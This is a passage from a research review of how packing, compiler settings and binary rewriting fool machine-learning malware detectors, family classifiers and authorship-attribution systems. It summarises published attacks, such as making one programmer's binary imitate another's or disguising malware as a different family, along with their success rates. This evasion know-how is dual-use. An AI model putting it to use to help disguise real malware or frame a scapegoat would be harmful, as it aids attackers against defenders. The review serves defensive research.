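Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, went back to the collection of Aghakhani and colleagues to find out which features a detector relies on. They used TRUSTEE, an existing tool that builds a readable imitation of a classifier. The tool gives files to the classifier, records its verdicts, and trains a small decision tree to predict those verdicts instead of the true labels. It does this many times with different samples and keeps a tree that agrees closely with the classifier. This agreement is called fidelity. For a tree $T$, a classifier $f$ and $n$ files, it is

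$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[T(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two verdicts match and as 0 otherwise. A person can then read off which features the tree uses and how much each contributes. Mohammed and Zhang looked up the leading features in actual files and judged, with the help of security experts, whether each reflected the program's behaviour.

They made six datasets of 8,792 files each. Half of every dataset was packed malware, while the benign half ranged from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. For each mix, they trained a neural network five times on different samples and applied TRUSTEE each time.

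With unpacked benign files and packed malware, the leading feature in four of the five runs was the text string `QQSV`. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Its four letters are the codes of four machine instructions that save values at the start of a function, a sequence that the researchers trace to Microsoft's compiler. The text extractor had misread these instructions as text, the reverse of the error Ali and colleagues found, in which a disassembler misread text as instructions. The sequence is readable only if the code is not compressed or encrypted, so the network was largely using it to tell unpacked files from packed ones. High entropy was another leading feature in some runs.

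Once the mix included packed benign files, the network relied on a different shortcut. The leading features were now mostly bytes from the digital certificates with which software publishers sign their programs. In the third mix, for instance, these byte sequences typically occurred in more than half of the benign files and about 4% of the malware. They remained dominant when every file was packed and packing could no longer distinguish the classes. A signature is a reasonable clue, though some well-known malware has carried a valid one, but it is evidence about the publisher and has no direct connection to packing or behaviour.

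Across all the mixes, Mohammed and Zhang judged 85–90% of the leading features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour. This supports their view that the composition of the data determines which shortcut a detector takes, but it is a weak measure of how much the detector relied on packing, because many of the counted features concern certificates or ordinary text. They also report no fidelity score for their trees. A small tree needs only one of several features that occur together, so it can make a classifier look more dependent on a single feature than it is. In a further test on the *EMBER* data, two runs each gave a different feature an importance of 100%, which looks more like instability in the trees than a property of the classifier.

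The audit is also limited because none of the six datasets contained unpacked malware, so an unpacked file was always benign and packing stayed informative in every mix except the last. Mohammed and Zhang report that a second type of classifier behaved like the neural network, but its five importance values in the most biased mix match the neural network's to three decimal places, so the agreement for that mix may be a copying error.

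### Packing rates and malware families

Dambra and colleagues approached the question from another side and covered both detection and family classification. Using signatures, they found packers or similar protection in 22% of their 67,000 malware samples. Some families had none, and in others 99% of the samples were packed. If packing harms classification, heavily packed families should have lower accuracy. The team tested this with the Pearson correlation between each family's packing rate $p_k$ and the accuracy $a_k$ of a static classifier on that family:

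$$r = \frac{\sum_k (p_k - \bar{p})(a_k - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient is 1 or −1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. It was 0.015 for detection and 0.0001 for family classification, and neither differed significantly from zero. With 670 families, a true correlation much stronger than 0.1 would probably have produced a significant result. Packing rates ranged widely, from 3% to 62%, among the ten families that the static classifier identified least accurately. Four of these families were viruses that attach themselves to other programs, so their files vary greatly.

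The classifiers did rely on different evidence for packed files. Dambra and colleagues measured the importance of each feature class by how much it helped the forest's trees to separate the labels, expressed here as a percentage of the total:

| Feature class | Detection, unpacked | Detection, packed | Families, unpacked | Families, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 49.3 | 62.2 | 38.6 | 53.7 |
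| Instructions | 22.7 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Strings | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| Sections | 6.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Imported functions | 4.4 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Headers | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Instructions lost more than half of their importance in both tasks, and most of that importance shifted to raw bytes. Headers and sections also became more important in detection. In family classification, sections were slightly less important for packed files than for unpacked ones. They were still more important than in the model trained on all files, where they accounted for 6.5% of the importance. Dambra and colleagues suggest that raw bytes still work because packers leave some parts of a file unchanged. Some packers also use weak encryption with a fixed key, so the same original code can produce the same encrypted bytes each time.

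None of this shows that packing is harmless to the prediction for an individual file. A correlation between family averages can be zero even if packed files always do worse, as in this invented example with 100 files per family:

| Family | Unpacked files labelled correctly | Packed files labelled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% |
| B | 20 of 20 | 65 of 80 | 85% |

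The classifier is equally accurate on the families despite their very different packing rates, yet all of its mistakes are on packed files. In family B, it may have learned to recognise the packer. That would raise its accuracy as long as the training and test files used the same packer, but would leave it vulnerable to a change of packer. Dambra and colleagues did not pack any files themselves to see whether the labels changed.

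Their packing rates were also incomplete. They call 22% a lower bound because signatures can miss custom packers, and such errors usually bias a correlation towards zero. The calculation covered only malware families, so it could not measure false alarms on packed benign files, the main problem Aghakhani and colleagues had found in detection.

Zhong and colleagues came closer to directly testing how packing affects family labeling by running classifiers on the same files before and after better unpacking. They used about 27,000 samples in 46 categories, each combining a malware type and a family name. They repaired the tools that identify packers, applied the matching unpackers, and compared the precision (the share of files given a label that belong to it) of 14 classifiers. Average precision rose by 13.6 percentage points. One classifier went from 0.01% to 95.3%, which suggests that something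 other than packing was wrong with it at first. The other 13 all improved, by an average of 7.4 points.

Packing can make unrelated malware look alike. One of the categories shared a packer with another, and the features of their packed files had similar distributions. One of the best classifiers had a precision of 36.8% on the first category before packing was removed and 100% afterwards. This gain is compatible with the null result of Dambra and colleagues, because a classifier can do equally well on heavily and lightly packed families and still do better once unpacking exposes the code. Zhong and colleagues measured the benefit of removing packing from a whole collection, but how often packing a single file would change its predicted family remains unknown.

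### Missing evidence on authorship

Comparable measurements for authorship are hard to find. According to Gray and colleagues, attribution systems either require unpacked samples or process packed ones to test whether any of the author's style remains. Their survey describes packing as an unsophisticated way to hide an author's identity, one that malware authors use by default.

Packing may affect authorship attribution more than family classification. Of the 53 features in the system of Caliskan and colleagues, 45 came from disassembling or decompiling the file. In a packed program, these tools would mostly process the stub, which the packer's developer wrote, and compressed data that they would misread as code. A classifier could then confuse two authors who used the same packer, or attribute one author's programs to two people if they were packed differently. In group attribution, a packer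 that one group happens to favour in the training data could become a false signal, as it can for a family. To test these predictions, which are based on how the systems work, researchers would need programs by known authors, each in packed and unpacked form, with the same packers spread evenly across the authors.

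## Experiments with compiler settings

Packing hides most of a program's code from static analysis, whereas compiler optimisation rewrites the code but leaves it readable. The optimised instructions reveal less about the programmer and more about the compiler. Developers optimise most of the software they release, so a classifier has to handle optimised code even when nobody is trying to evade it.

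### How a loop disappears

The shrinking loop that Ali and colleagues reprint comes from *Optimization to the Rescue* (Jacobsen, Rahaman and Debray, 2021). A short program reads a number and passes it to a separate function, along with the constant 3. The function counts down from 3 to 1. On each pass, it adds twice the counter to the number if the counter is even, and otherwise subtracts 1. At the end it prints the result.

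The compiler first inlines the function, copying its body into the main program. This removes the call and the passing of values that separated the two functions. The compiled code of a programmer who likes small helper functions then looks like that of one who writes everything in a single block.

After this step the compiler can determine that the count always starts at 3, so it replaces the loop with three copies of its body. The classifier can no longer detect whether the programmer counted up or down, or which kind of loop the programmer preferred.

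In each copy the counter has a known value, so the compiler can work out in advance whether it is even. The compiler then keeps only the branch that applies and deletes the check and the counter. Three steps of arithmetic remain: subtract 1, add 4, subtract 1. The review *SoK* (2026) explains that different source programs can compile to the same instructions. No decompiler can therefore reliably recover the original.

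Some traces survive all three stages, including the calls to the library functions that read and print the number, and the text that sets the output format. But optimisation can remove library calls. *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference* (Ren, Ho and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the compiler replaces a call that copies text with instructions that write the text straight into memory.

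Compilers routinely inline functions. In *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications*, Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025) studied eight packages of ordinary software and found that, at the usual optimisation levels, the compiler inlined about a third of a program's functions on average, and up to two-thirds in some programs. The effect on style therefore depends on the program. In the example, each step made the next one possible. A program without suitable loops or small functions might hardly change. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how much optimisation altered the features of contest programs, and found that almost all of them changed to some degree, mostly moderately but in a few cases extremely.

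### An attack on authorship attribution

Jacobsen and colleagues wanted to protect programmers who publish anonymously. They used compiler settings because such programmers already rely on a compiler and may not trust a separate tool that rewrites their code. They targeted the system of Caliskan and colleagues, which was trained on Google Code Jam entries.

They assumed a gray-box attacker who knows the candidate authors and can collect samples of their code. The attacker can compile a program with any settings, submit the result, and see the predicted author and the classifier's confidence, but cannot see the features or the model. Jacobsen (2021) calls the attack black-box in *Evading Stylistic Analysis of Binary Programs Using Adversarial Learning*, a bachelor's thesis on the same work. That is nearly accurate, since the attacker's only extra knowledge is about the candidates.

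The defender had four classifiers, each trained on programs compiled at one of four standard optimisation levels. An altered program $z'$ by author $y$ counted as a success only if all four were wrong:

$$f_j(\varphi(z')) \neq y \quad \text{for } j = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

This rule favours the defender, because one correct answer out of four counted as defeating the attack. A real analyst would get up to four different names and have to decide which to believe.

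| Program | Success rate | Average attempts when successful | Average confidence in the true author when unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 4.4 | 19% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 31% |
| 3 | 70% | 1.0 | 29% |
| 4 | 30% | 2.0 | 35% |
| All four | 55% | 2.3 | 30% |

Most successes came within a few attempts. If the first attempts failed, continuing to 100 usually failed too, although the classifiers' confidence kept falling slightly.

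The overall rate of 55% is very imprecise because the team tested only four programs. The published averages are consistent with ten runs per program, which would mean 22 successes in 40 runs. If those runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would range from about 40% to 70%, but it would apply only to these four programs. Estimating the rate for other programs requires treating each program as a single observation, which widens the interval to roughly 25% to 85%. This wider interval also assumes that success rates follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with four values. The experiment shows that compiler settings can defeat this system on some programs, but it provides little evidence of how many.

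Even the failed runs may have helped the programmer, because the best of the four classifiers had an average confidence of only 30% in the true author. A system that gave no answer at such low confidence would often have named nobody, which is enough for a programmer who only wants to stay anonymous. The experiment did not test imitation.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from changes in style. Optimisation changes the length of the code, which shifts the section positions that the system misreads as instructions, so the attack may have worked partly by disturbing these accidental features. But names and text in the file mostly stay the same, which should have made the attack harder. Four years after the attack, Debray and Rahaman took part in the replication that uncovered the misread data.

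### How far settings can change a binary

In a related study that did not involve identifying authors, Ren and colleagues looked for compiler settings that made a program as different as possible from an unoptimised build of the same program. They compiled benchmark programs and common utilities with the compilers GCC and LLVM, and measured the difference with BinHunt, which compares control flow and checks whether basic blocks compute the same thing. BinHunt's score runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean greater difference.

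Earlier studies had usually treated the highest standard optimisation level as the hardest case. Ren and colleagues found settings that changed the code more than this level did in all 42 cases, by an average of 18% with LLVM and 15% with GCC. The average BinHunt difference score with GCC was 0.77. Coreutils and OpenSSL, which are unrelated, scored 0.79 when compared, so BinHunt could barely distinguish another build of the same program from an unrelated program. In the most altered build of Coreutils, it could match only 11% of the control-flow graph's connections to those of the unoptimised build, compared with 37% at the highest standard level.

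The altered programs passed all the tests supplied with them. Compilers are designed to preserve a program's results, so changing their settings is less likely to break a program than editing the finished binary. But compilers are not designed to preserve everything a programmer may care about. For example, a compiler can delete an instruction that wipes a password from memory if the program never reads that memory again. *Improving Security Tasks Using Compiler Provenance Information Recovered At the Binary-Level* (Du, Alrawi and colleagues, 2023) reports 53 information leaks of this kind in ten popular projects.

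BinHunt compares the structure of two files, while an authorship classifier uses whatever features distinguish one person's programs from another's. A difference score of 0.77 therefore does not mean that a classifier would be wrong 77% of the time. A program could change almost completely but keep an error message that reveals its author, or change only slightly but in the features that the classifier uses.

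Ren and colleagues also tested tools that search for the same function in two binaries. On malware built with the altered settings, the share of functions for which the tools ranked the correct match first fell from 0.75 to 0.26. This task is closer to family classification than to authorship attribution, since members of a family share functions, but the tools did not assign family labels. In another test, which covered only malware detection, the number of antivirus products that flagged two leaked malware programs fell by more than half. The products that still flagged them relied on stored data or library calls, which the settings did not change.

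### Compiler provenance

Caliskan and colleagues proposed matching the compiler and settings of the training programs to those of the unknown file. An analyst has to infer the file's compiler and settings from the file itself, which is known as compiler provenance recovery. Researchers usually define provenance as the compiler's family, version and optimisation level, according to *Revisiting Lightweight Compiler Provenance Recovery on ARM Binaries* (2023). The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes recent methods that apply neural networks to control-flow graphs, or turn the binary into an image and look for visual patterns characteristic of the compiler.

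An optimisation level describes a compiler's settings only coarsely. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, GCC can perform about 200 independent optimisations. If a programmer can switch each one on or off, there are $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Some would conflict, but the rest still vastly outnumber the standard levels. A provenance classifier that can recognise only those levels has to assign a file with unusual settings to one of them. The analyst then trains the authorship classifier on programs compiled at that level, so the training data does not match the file. The four classifiers in the experiment represented a defender who chooses the level perfectly, and they still failed in more than half of the runs.

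Finer recovery has become possible since then. Du and colleagues trained models to recognise 68 separate compiler passes, which are individual rewriting steps, in each function of a binary. They used more than 27,000 programs built with one version of LLVM. The average F1 score was 84.4%. (F1 combines the share of reported passes that really ran with the share of actual passes that the model found.)

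Du and colleagues also explain why knowing the correct optimisation level is not enough to determine which passes the compiler applied to a function. In the version of LLVM they studied, the lowest level with optimisation includes at least 61 passes, the next adds 13 and the highest adds two more. The compiler skips a pass if the function lacks the necessary structure, such as a loop, or if the change would not make the program faster. It can therefore apply different passes to two functions in the same file at the same level.

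Recovering individual passes still doesn't give the analyst a matching training set. A model that identified each of the 68 passes with 95% accuracy, and made its errors independently, would get all of them right for $0.95^{68}$, or about 3%, of functions. The analyst may not need all 68, since some passes hardly affect the features used for attribution, but would need to know which ones matter. Coarse recovery remains common in research. In *Pretraining on Call Graphs* (2026), for example, the model chooses among five standard optimization levels.

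Provenance can also be evidence of authorship. Du and colleagues note that analysts could use it to attribute malware, on the assumption that one author tends to keep the same compiler and options. If $x$ stands for the features, $a$ for the author and $s$ for the settings, the features that a classifier can expect from an author are a mixture:

$$P(x \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(x \mid a, s)$$

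The first factor on the right describes how the author tends to choose settings, and the second describes what the author's programs look like under given settings. In experiments on contest entries, researchers compile every program in the same way, so the first factor carries no information about authorship. With real malware it may carry a lot, but an author can change the settings without rewriting any code.

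### Deliberate evasion or unfamiliar data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it later has to label. A new compiler version can cause it without any attacker. In an attack, someone chooses compiler settings to cause an error. The two problems need different remedies, because more varied training data may solve the problem of unfamiliar settings, but an attacker can keep searching for settings that the training data does not cover.

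Jacobsen and colleagues carried out an attack, since they used the classifiers' outputs to choose settings, but their results look more like distribution shift. Most successes came almost at once, whereas success should have become more common as the attacker collected more outputs if those outputs had been important. The classifiers seem to have failed mainly because the settings were unfamiliar. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that a defender could train on a representative range of settings, and that an attacker might respond by choosing settings less predictably, but they tested neither idea.

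Ali and colleagues found lower accuracy on optimised code even when the training and test programs had the same optimisation level, so a mismatch between levels cannot explain all the errors that optimisation causes. Optimisation probably also removes some of the evidence that classifiers use.

In the newer study, Abusabha and colleagues trained six classifiers to identify malware families, using 12,727 collected samples from ten families, mostly malware for internet-connected devices. Average accuracy on collected malware was 87%. The researchers then compiled the leaked source code of two families, Mirai and Gafgyt, with settings that cause far more inlining than usual. Accuracy on these files was 44%.

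Inlining may have caused much of this drop, but how much is unclear, because the collected samples and the new ones could also differ in compiler version, source version or other settings. The published comparison includes no files that the team compiled from the same source with ordinary settings. The test also covered only two of the ten families, so its average is a poor guide to the other eight. The random forest scored 50% with almost no variation between runs, as it would if it always recognised one family and never the other.

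The same study did compare extreme inlining with normal inlining in its tests of tools that match functions. Normal inlining lowered the tools' F1 score by 3.6% on average, and extreme inlining lowered it by 12.6%. The larger drop under the less common setting is what one would expect if the tools had trouble with unfamiliar code, but heavier inlining also destroys more of the original structure.

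*OCEAN* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that varied training data helps. Its system compares two functions from a binary and estimates whether the same person wrote them. The researchers trained it on 464 open-source projects built with many settings and tested it on other projects at four standard optimisation levels. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random pair by different authors; guessing gives 0.5. The system scored 0.82 without optimisation and between 0.82 and 0.86 with it. It scored highest at a level that the researchers think may have been the most common in the training data.

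This fits the idea that classifiers mainly fail on settings they haven't seen, but the test doesn't compare the system with the same system trained at a single level, and it includes no unusual combinations of settings. The system may also have recognised similar subject matter rather than style, because both functions in a pair always came from the same program, and a developer often writes many functions for one part of a project.

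Outside the laboratory, the reason for unusual settings is often unknown. Ren and colleagues tracked Mirai samples for a year and counted 142 kinds of non-standard compiler settings. They estimated that, by December 2019, up to 42% of samples were built with such settings. Fewer antivirus products detected these samples, and the researchers concluded that malware developers were using compiler settings to evade detection. This is plausible, but they inferred the settings with a provenance classifier, which can make mistakes. They also point out that developers of ordinary software for small devices use custom settings to improve performance. Mirai runs on such devices, so some of its developers may have only wanted a faster program.

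## Experiments that alter compiled programs to hide or imitate an author

Changing compiler settings requires the source code and alters many features at once, with little control over which. Meng, Miller and Jha (2018), in *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, instead edited compiled binaries and used their knowledge of the classifier to choose which features to change. They also measured how often one programmer's work could pass for that of a specific other programmer chosen in advance, which the compiler experiments had not measured.

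They describe their project as the first to evade authorship attribution of binaries. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (2017) had already reported how well existing attribution systems handled rewritten source code, obfuscation tools and different compilers, using 400 programs by 50 authors. But nobody had tailored these general-purpose changes to a classifier or used them to make it name a particular wrong author.

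### A white-box attack on contest programs

The target was again the system of Caliskan and colleagues. Meng and colleagues obtained the original Google Code Jam source files and feature-extraction code, and trained new classifiers on programs compiled for 64-bit processors without optimisation. They drew 5 to 100 authors at random from about 1,000, with an average of eight programs each, and set aside roughly one program per author for testing. They did this five times for each number of authors and averaged the results.

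These experiments assume a white-box attacker. The team attacked only test programs that the classifier had labelled correctly. For each program, they made one attempt at untargeted evasion and one attempt to imitate each of the other candidate authors, so with 100 candidates they made 99 imitation attempts per program.

| Candidate authors | Classifier accuracy before the attack | Success of untargeted evasion | Success of imitation |
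|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| 15 | 100% | 93% | 51% |
| 30 | 89% | 98% | 47% |
| 50 | 86% | 100% | 31% |
| 100 | 82% | 100% | 14% |

Robust accuracy under untargeted evasion was therefore 12% with 5 authors, about 2% with 30, and zero or nearly zero with 50 or more.

With 100 authors, Meng and colleagues' classifier was right 82% of the time, as the accuracy column shows, compared with 96% in the original study and 63% in the replication by Ali and colleagues. Meng and colleagues used the original contest collection, so a change of collection can't be the only reason later researchers got lower figures. The compiler version and processor type also differed.

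The numbers in the first row come from only about 25 programs (five authors with one test program each, repeated five times). The 88% therefore corresponds to 22 successes and three failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 96%. In the experiment with 100 authors, the classifier had labelled about 410 programs correctly, which gives roughly 40,000 imitation attempts. Those attempts are not independent, since many involve the same program or target, but the low imitation rate is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

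### Why more candidates help one attack and hinder the other

Let $h_i$ be the classifier's score for candidate $i$, $x'$ the features of the altered program and $y$ its true author. Untargeted evasion succeeds if at least one other candidate overtakes the true author:

$$\max_{j \neq y} h_j(x') > h_y(x')$$

To imitate a chosen author $t$, the attacker has to put that author ahead of everyone else:

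$$h_t(x') > \max_{j \neq t} h_j(x')$$

Adding a candidate author adds a term to the maximum in both conditions. This makes it easier to hide the true author, because there is one more candidate who might outscore them. It also makes it harder to imitate a chosen author, who must now outscore the added candidate too.

The classifier was also less accurate with larger groups of candidate authors before any attack. It may have favoured the true author by a narrower margin on the programs it still labelled correctly, which would make evasion easier. However, successful untargeted attempts did not need fewer changes as the groups grew, and altered between 9 and 11 features on average for every group size.

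With only five candidate authors, untargeted evasion and imitation succeeded equally often. Imitation is a special case of evasion, so a program that resists evasion should normally resist imitation too. If the three or so programs that resisted evasion also resisted every attempt at imitation, the attack could make every other program look like the work of any of the four wrong authors. The two success rates differed only when there were more candidates.

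Meng and colleagues report average success rates of 96% for untargeted evasion and 46% for imitation. These are plain averages of the five rows, so the test with 5 authors counts as much as the test with 100. Leaving out the first row would lower the imitation figure to 36%. Counting every attempt equally would instead lower it to about 20%, because most attempts were made among 100 authors. None of these averages is much use for predicting whether imitation will succeed in a given case, because that depends mainly on the number of candidates.

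In an earlier experiment, Simko and colleagues asked programmers to edit source code by hand and saw no clear connection between the number of candidates and the ease of imitation. Meng (2018), in *Fine-Grained Binary Code Authorship Analysis*, a dissertation that includes the same attack, points out that they tried only five targets regardless of the size of the group. That would make their estimates noisier, but random noise alone would not hide a fall as steep as the one from 88% to 14%. The choice of targets, or the difference between people editing source code and a program editing binaries, may also have contributed.

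### Imitation compared with chance

A success rate of 14% sounds low, but some imitation would happen by accident. Suppose that an attack always causes an error and that the errors fall evenly on the wrong authors. With $K$ candidates, it would hit a chosen author at the rate

$$\frac{1}{K-1}$$

This is 25% for 5 candidates and about 1% for 100.

| Candidate authors | Imitation expected by chance | Imitation measured | Measured rate divided by chance rate |
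|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 88% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 7.1% | 51% | 7.1 |
| 30 | 3.4% | 47% | 13.6 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 31% | 15.2 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 14% | 13.9 |

The attack therefore did far better than chance in every setting, and its advantage over chance was larger with 100 candidates than with 5. Because the team tried every wrong author for every program, the last column also shows how many authors each program could imitate on average. This was 3.5 out of 4 with 5 candidates and about 14 out of 99 with 100. So an attacker who needs to incriminate one particular person will usually fail in a large group, but one who would accept any of several scapegoats may have more to choose from than in a small group.

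A classifier's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across authors. It may tend to attribute unusual programs to a few authors whose own work is varied, which would make them easy to imitate, perhaps even by accident. Others might be almost impossible to imitate. An average of 14% could mean a rate near 14% for every author, or a rate of 100% for 14% of them and zero for the rest. Meng and colleagues do not break down their results by target, so the risk to any one programmer is unknown.

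The chance rate also describes a single blind attempt, whereas an attacker can keep trying. Meng and colleagues tested this by changing the features at random, with thousands of tries allowed per program. This succeeded fairly often at untargeted evasion but rarely at imitation. Repeated attempts alone do not explain the results in the table, and the comparison is further evidence that hiding an author is much easier than imitating one.

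### Features that depend on each other

Meng and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one 30-author classifier to zero by changing only the feature values it received, without producing programs to match. Altering a real program would be harder, because many of the features they changed were tied to others and could not be set separately.

One kind of dependence arises because some features contain others. If the classifier counts single instructions $a$ and $b$ and also the sequence $ab$, then every program has to satisfy

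$$n(ab) \le \min\{n(a),\, n(b)\}$$

where $n$ is the number of occurrences. An attacker who ignores this may aim for a list of numbers that no program can have, like a text that contains the phrase "ice cream" but not the word "ice".

Features can also depend on each other because several tools measure the same thing. A call to one library function may appear in the output of both disassemblers and again in the decompiled code. The classifier treats these as three features, but they describe one fact about the program and normally change together. In a later replication by Ali and colleagues, eight of the most influential features corresponded to `scanf`, a single function for reading input.

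Dependencies between features matter more for imitation than for untargeted evasion. An attacker hiding the true author can use any valid combination of features that lowers that author's score enough, but imitation requires a combination that favours the target over all rivals, and a change that helps the target may require other changes that help a rival. Even for untargeted evasion, random changes that took the dependencies into account succeeded much more often than random changes that did not.

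Even so, 0 to 20 other features changed in each program as side effects, compared with about ten deliberate changes. Most came from the file's header, which ndisasm disassembles as if it were instructions. These side effects did not affect any predictions. Meng and colleagues were not surprised, because they considered a header unlikely to carry information about an author. But in the replication, numbers such as section positions were among the features that influenced the classifier, which fits poorly with their explanation. The side effects may instead have been harmless because, for example, they were too few to outweigh the deliberate changes.

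### What the failed attempts had in common

The team failed only when they could not find a suitable set of feature values, before they had built a new file. Once they had found those values, they could always produce a binary that the classifier mislabelled.

Untargeted evasion failed only in a few programs, where features the team could not alter were enough to identify the author. The team had developed ways to alter features based on instructions, but not those based on control flow or decompiled code. The same limitation explained about 34% of the failed imitations. In the other 66%, the team found no set of feature values that both belonged to a real program and led the classifier to the chosen author.

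These failures are weak evidence that control flow makes a classifier robust. Control-flow features resisted the attack because nobody had tried to change them, and compiler optimisation can change them substantially. The imitation failures don't prove that the remaining targets were impossible to imitate, because Meng and colleagues captured only simple linear dependencies between features and expected a better search to find more solutions. Their success rates are more like a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could do to this classifier.

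### How much the attack had to do with style

Some of the features the team changed had little to do with how anyone programs. In one 30-author test, changing only the features from ndisasm cut accuracy from 90% to 45%. Because ndisasm also decodes data as if it were code, an attacker can alter many of its features without changing any instruction that runs. One apparent multiplication instruction was the end of a source file's name, including three characters of the contestant's username. Meng and colleagues warned in 2018 that no real investigation would offer such a clue, and seven years later the replication again found file names among the leading features.

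A classifier that read only real code might still have been fooled. Changing features from radare2 as well, which usually come from real code, reduced accuracy in the same test to 7%. Across the attacks with 30 authors, the team altered function calls more often than any other property, and concluded that the classifiers relied heavily on calls to identify people. This is plausible, since programmers have favourite library functions. But the count also depends on which features were easy to change, so it doesn't measure how much the classifiers relied on each kind of feature.

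Meng and colleagues did not retrain the classifier without the misread data and attack it again, which would have been informative. Removing that data would have denied the attacker the easiest changes, but it would also have removed some of the evidence that made the classifier accurate. They recommended that designers avoid features that are easy to fake, and suggested retraining on altered programs, which they did not try.

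### Traces of the rewriting

Meng and colleagues altered the binaries with a general-purpose rewriting tool, which adds code sections to every file it modifies, along with jumps to them from the original code. They argue that these additions do not give an attacker away, because developers also use the tool for legitimate purposes such as making software more secure.

That is a reasonable defence against automatic rejection of such files, but it is less convincing if an analyst looks at one, because the traces show that someone modified the program after compiling it. Cortellazzi and colleagues later required that a change leave no telltale artifacts, and the attack would probably fail that requirement. This may be acceptable to a programmer who only wants to stay anonymous, since the analyst might distrust the predicted name but would still not know the right one. Signs of tampering do more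 damage to imitation, which depends on somebody believing the false name.

The evidence that the altered programs still worked is also indirect. The team designed each type of change to preserve behaviour and explained why it should, but they defined success by the predicted label alone. They do not report how many altered programs still solved their contest problems.

### From contest programs to malware

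The contest entries were short, unpacked and unoptimised, each had one author, and none was malware. Malware authors often strip symbol names or pack the file. This would remove some of the evidence that the classifier used and some of the features that the attacker changed, so the success rate could go up or down. A larger program might also carry more independent signs of its author, in which case changing ten features would matter less.

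Few malware authors would know as much about the classifier as this attacker did. The attacker could test altered programs against the model they had to fool, so the results do not measure how often the same programs would fool a classifier the attacker had never seen. Gray and colleagues expect other systems that assign one author to each binary to be vulnerable too, but they did not test this. The systems in their survey had few features in common, so a change that misleads one might not affect another.

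The dissertation describes a classifier that predicts an author separately for each basic block of a program, with 71% accuracy among 700 authors. Meng notes that many of the attack's changes would not work against it, because they add new blocks and leave the style of the old ones unchanged. Whether an attack designed for such a classifier would succeed remained a question for future research, as did attacks that aim to make a classifier give no answer.

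The study involved no human analysts. An investigator can compare a file with earlier versions, examine the servers it contacts and ask who would benefit from the attack, and none of this depends on the features that Meng and colleagues changed. Getting a classifier to attribute a program to a certain author is also much easier than persuading someone who knows that author's work well.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the attack. Ali and colleagues rebuilt the classifier but explicitly left deliberate evasion out of their study. The compiler experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues supports the conclusion that the system is fragile, but it provides no evidence about imitation. *RoMA* (2025), a more recent study of robustness, uses real malware and classifiers that attribute it to hacking groups from its raw bytes. The figures from 88% down to 14% still come from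 one team and one type of classifier.

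## Experiments against malware family classifiers

The contest experiments by Meng and colleagues made one person's program look like another's. Other researchers have made malware from one family look like malware from a different family. A wrong family label can cause harm even if the classifier still classifies the file as malicious, because people use the label to decide what to do next.

### What a wrong family label can do

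Security teams receive more suspicious files than they can study, so they choose which ones to examine closely, based partly on each file's predicted family. This process is called triage. *Picking on the family* (Calleja, Martín and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who disguises malware from a fairly new family as malware from a family that attracts less scrutiny. Antivirus software may still block the file, but analysts may never find the new server addresses or exploits inside it, which could have helped them find other infected devices.

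A wrong label can also lead to the wrong response. A company that believes it has found a password stealer will reset passwords, which does little if the program actually encrypts files for ransom. *Deceiving Portable Executable Malware Classifiers into Targeted Misclassification with Practical Adversarial Samples* (Kucuk and Yan, 2020) gives the example of a harmless program that a classifier mistakes for Stuxnet, a well-known cyberweapon. The mistake could cause panic or divert defenders. Kucuk and Yan think ordinary criminals care more about avoiding detection, and that false family labels are more useful in conflicts between organisations or states.

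Threat reports contain many wrong family labels even without such attacks. According to *MALET & Katalina* (2026), antivirus products often assign password-stealing malware for Apple computers to a family called AMOS, including programs with unrelated code. *ClarAVy* (2025) describes 47 files that its labelling tool wrongly assigned to NukeSped, a family associated with the North Korean group Lazarus. The files belonged to 33 other families, all attributed to North Korean groups. Antivirus products seem to use NukeSped as a catch-all for malware they associate with North Korea. Readers of these labels would identify the country correctly but overestimate how often NukeSped was used.

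A deliberately caused error would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary labeling error, and the label it replaced might already have been wrong. Bai and colleagues examined 7,243 Android samples for which two automatic tools had each named a family. Both tools named the correct family for 56% of the samples and a wrong one for 33%.

### An Android classifier and a single feature

Calleja and colleagues attacked RevealDroid, an Android malware classifier. It records which system functions an app calls, which system events it refers to, and how sensitive data can move through the app. According to *DWFS-Obfuscation* (2025), RevealDroid had identified families with 95% accuracy in earlier tests, but those tests included only relatively simple obfuscation.

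The team began with 5,198 malicious apps from 54 families. The tool that traces data flows crashed on many of them or took too long, which left 1,919 apps from 29 families. The team trained a single decision tree on two-thirds of these apps, and it was 88% accurate on the rest.

They assumed an attacker who knew the features and could submit any number of feature lists to the classifier, seeing the predicted family and the classifier's confidence for each. The paper also describes the attacker as having "full knowledge" of the classifier, but the search used only the features and these outputs, so the attack was gray-box. The attacker could add features but not remove any, because removing something the app needs could break it.

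The researchers attacked ten apps from each family. They obtained wrong labels for apps from 28 of the 29 families, usually by adding a single feature. The first 50 queries were enough to find a solution. The search produced 14,000 altered feature lists for 280 apps within about two minutes.

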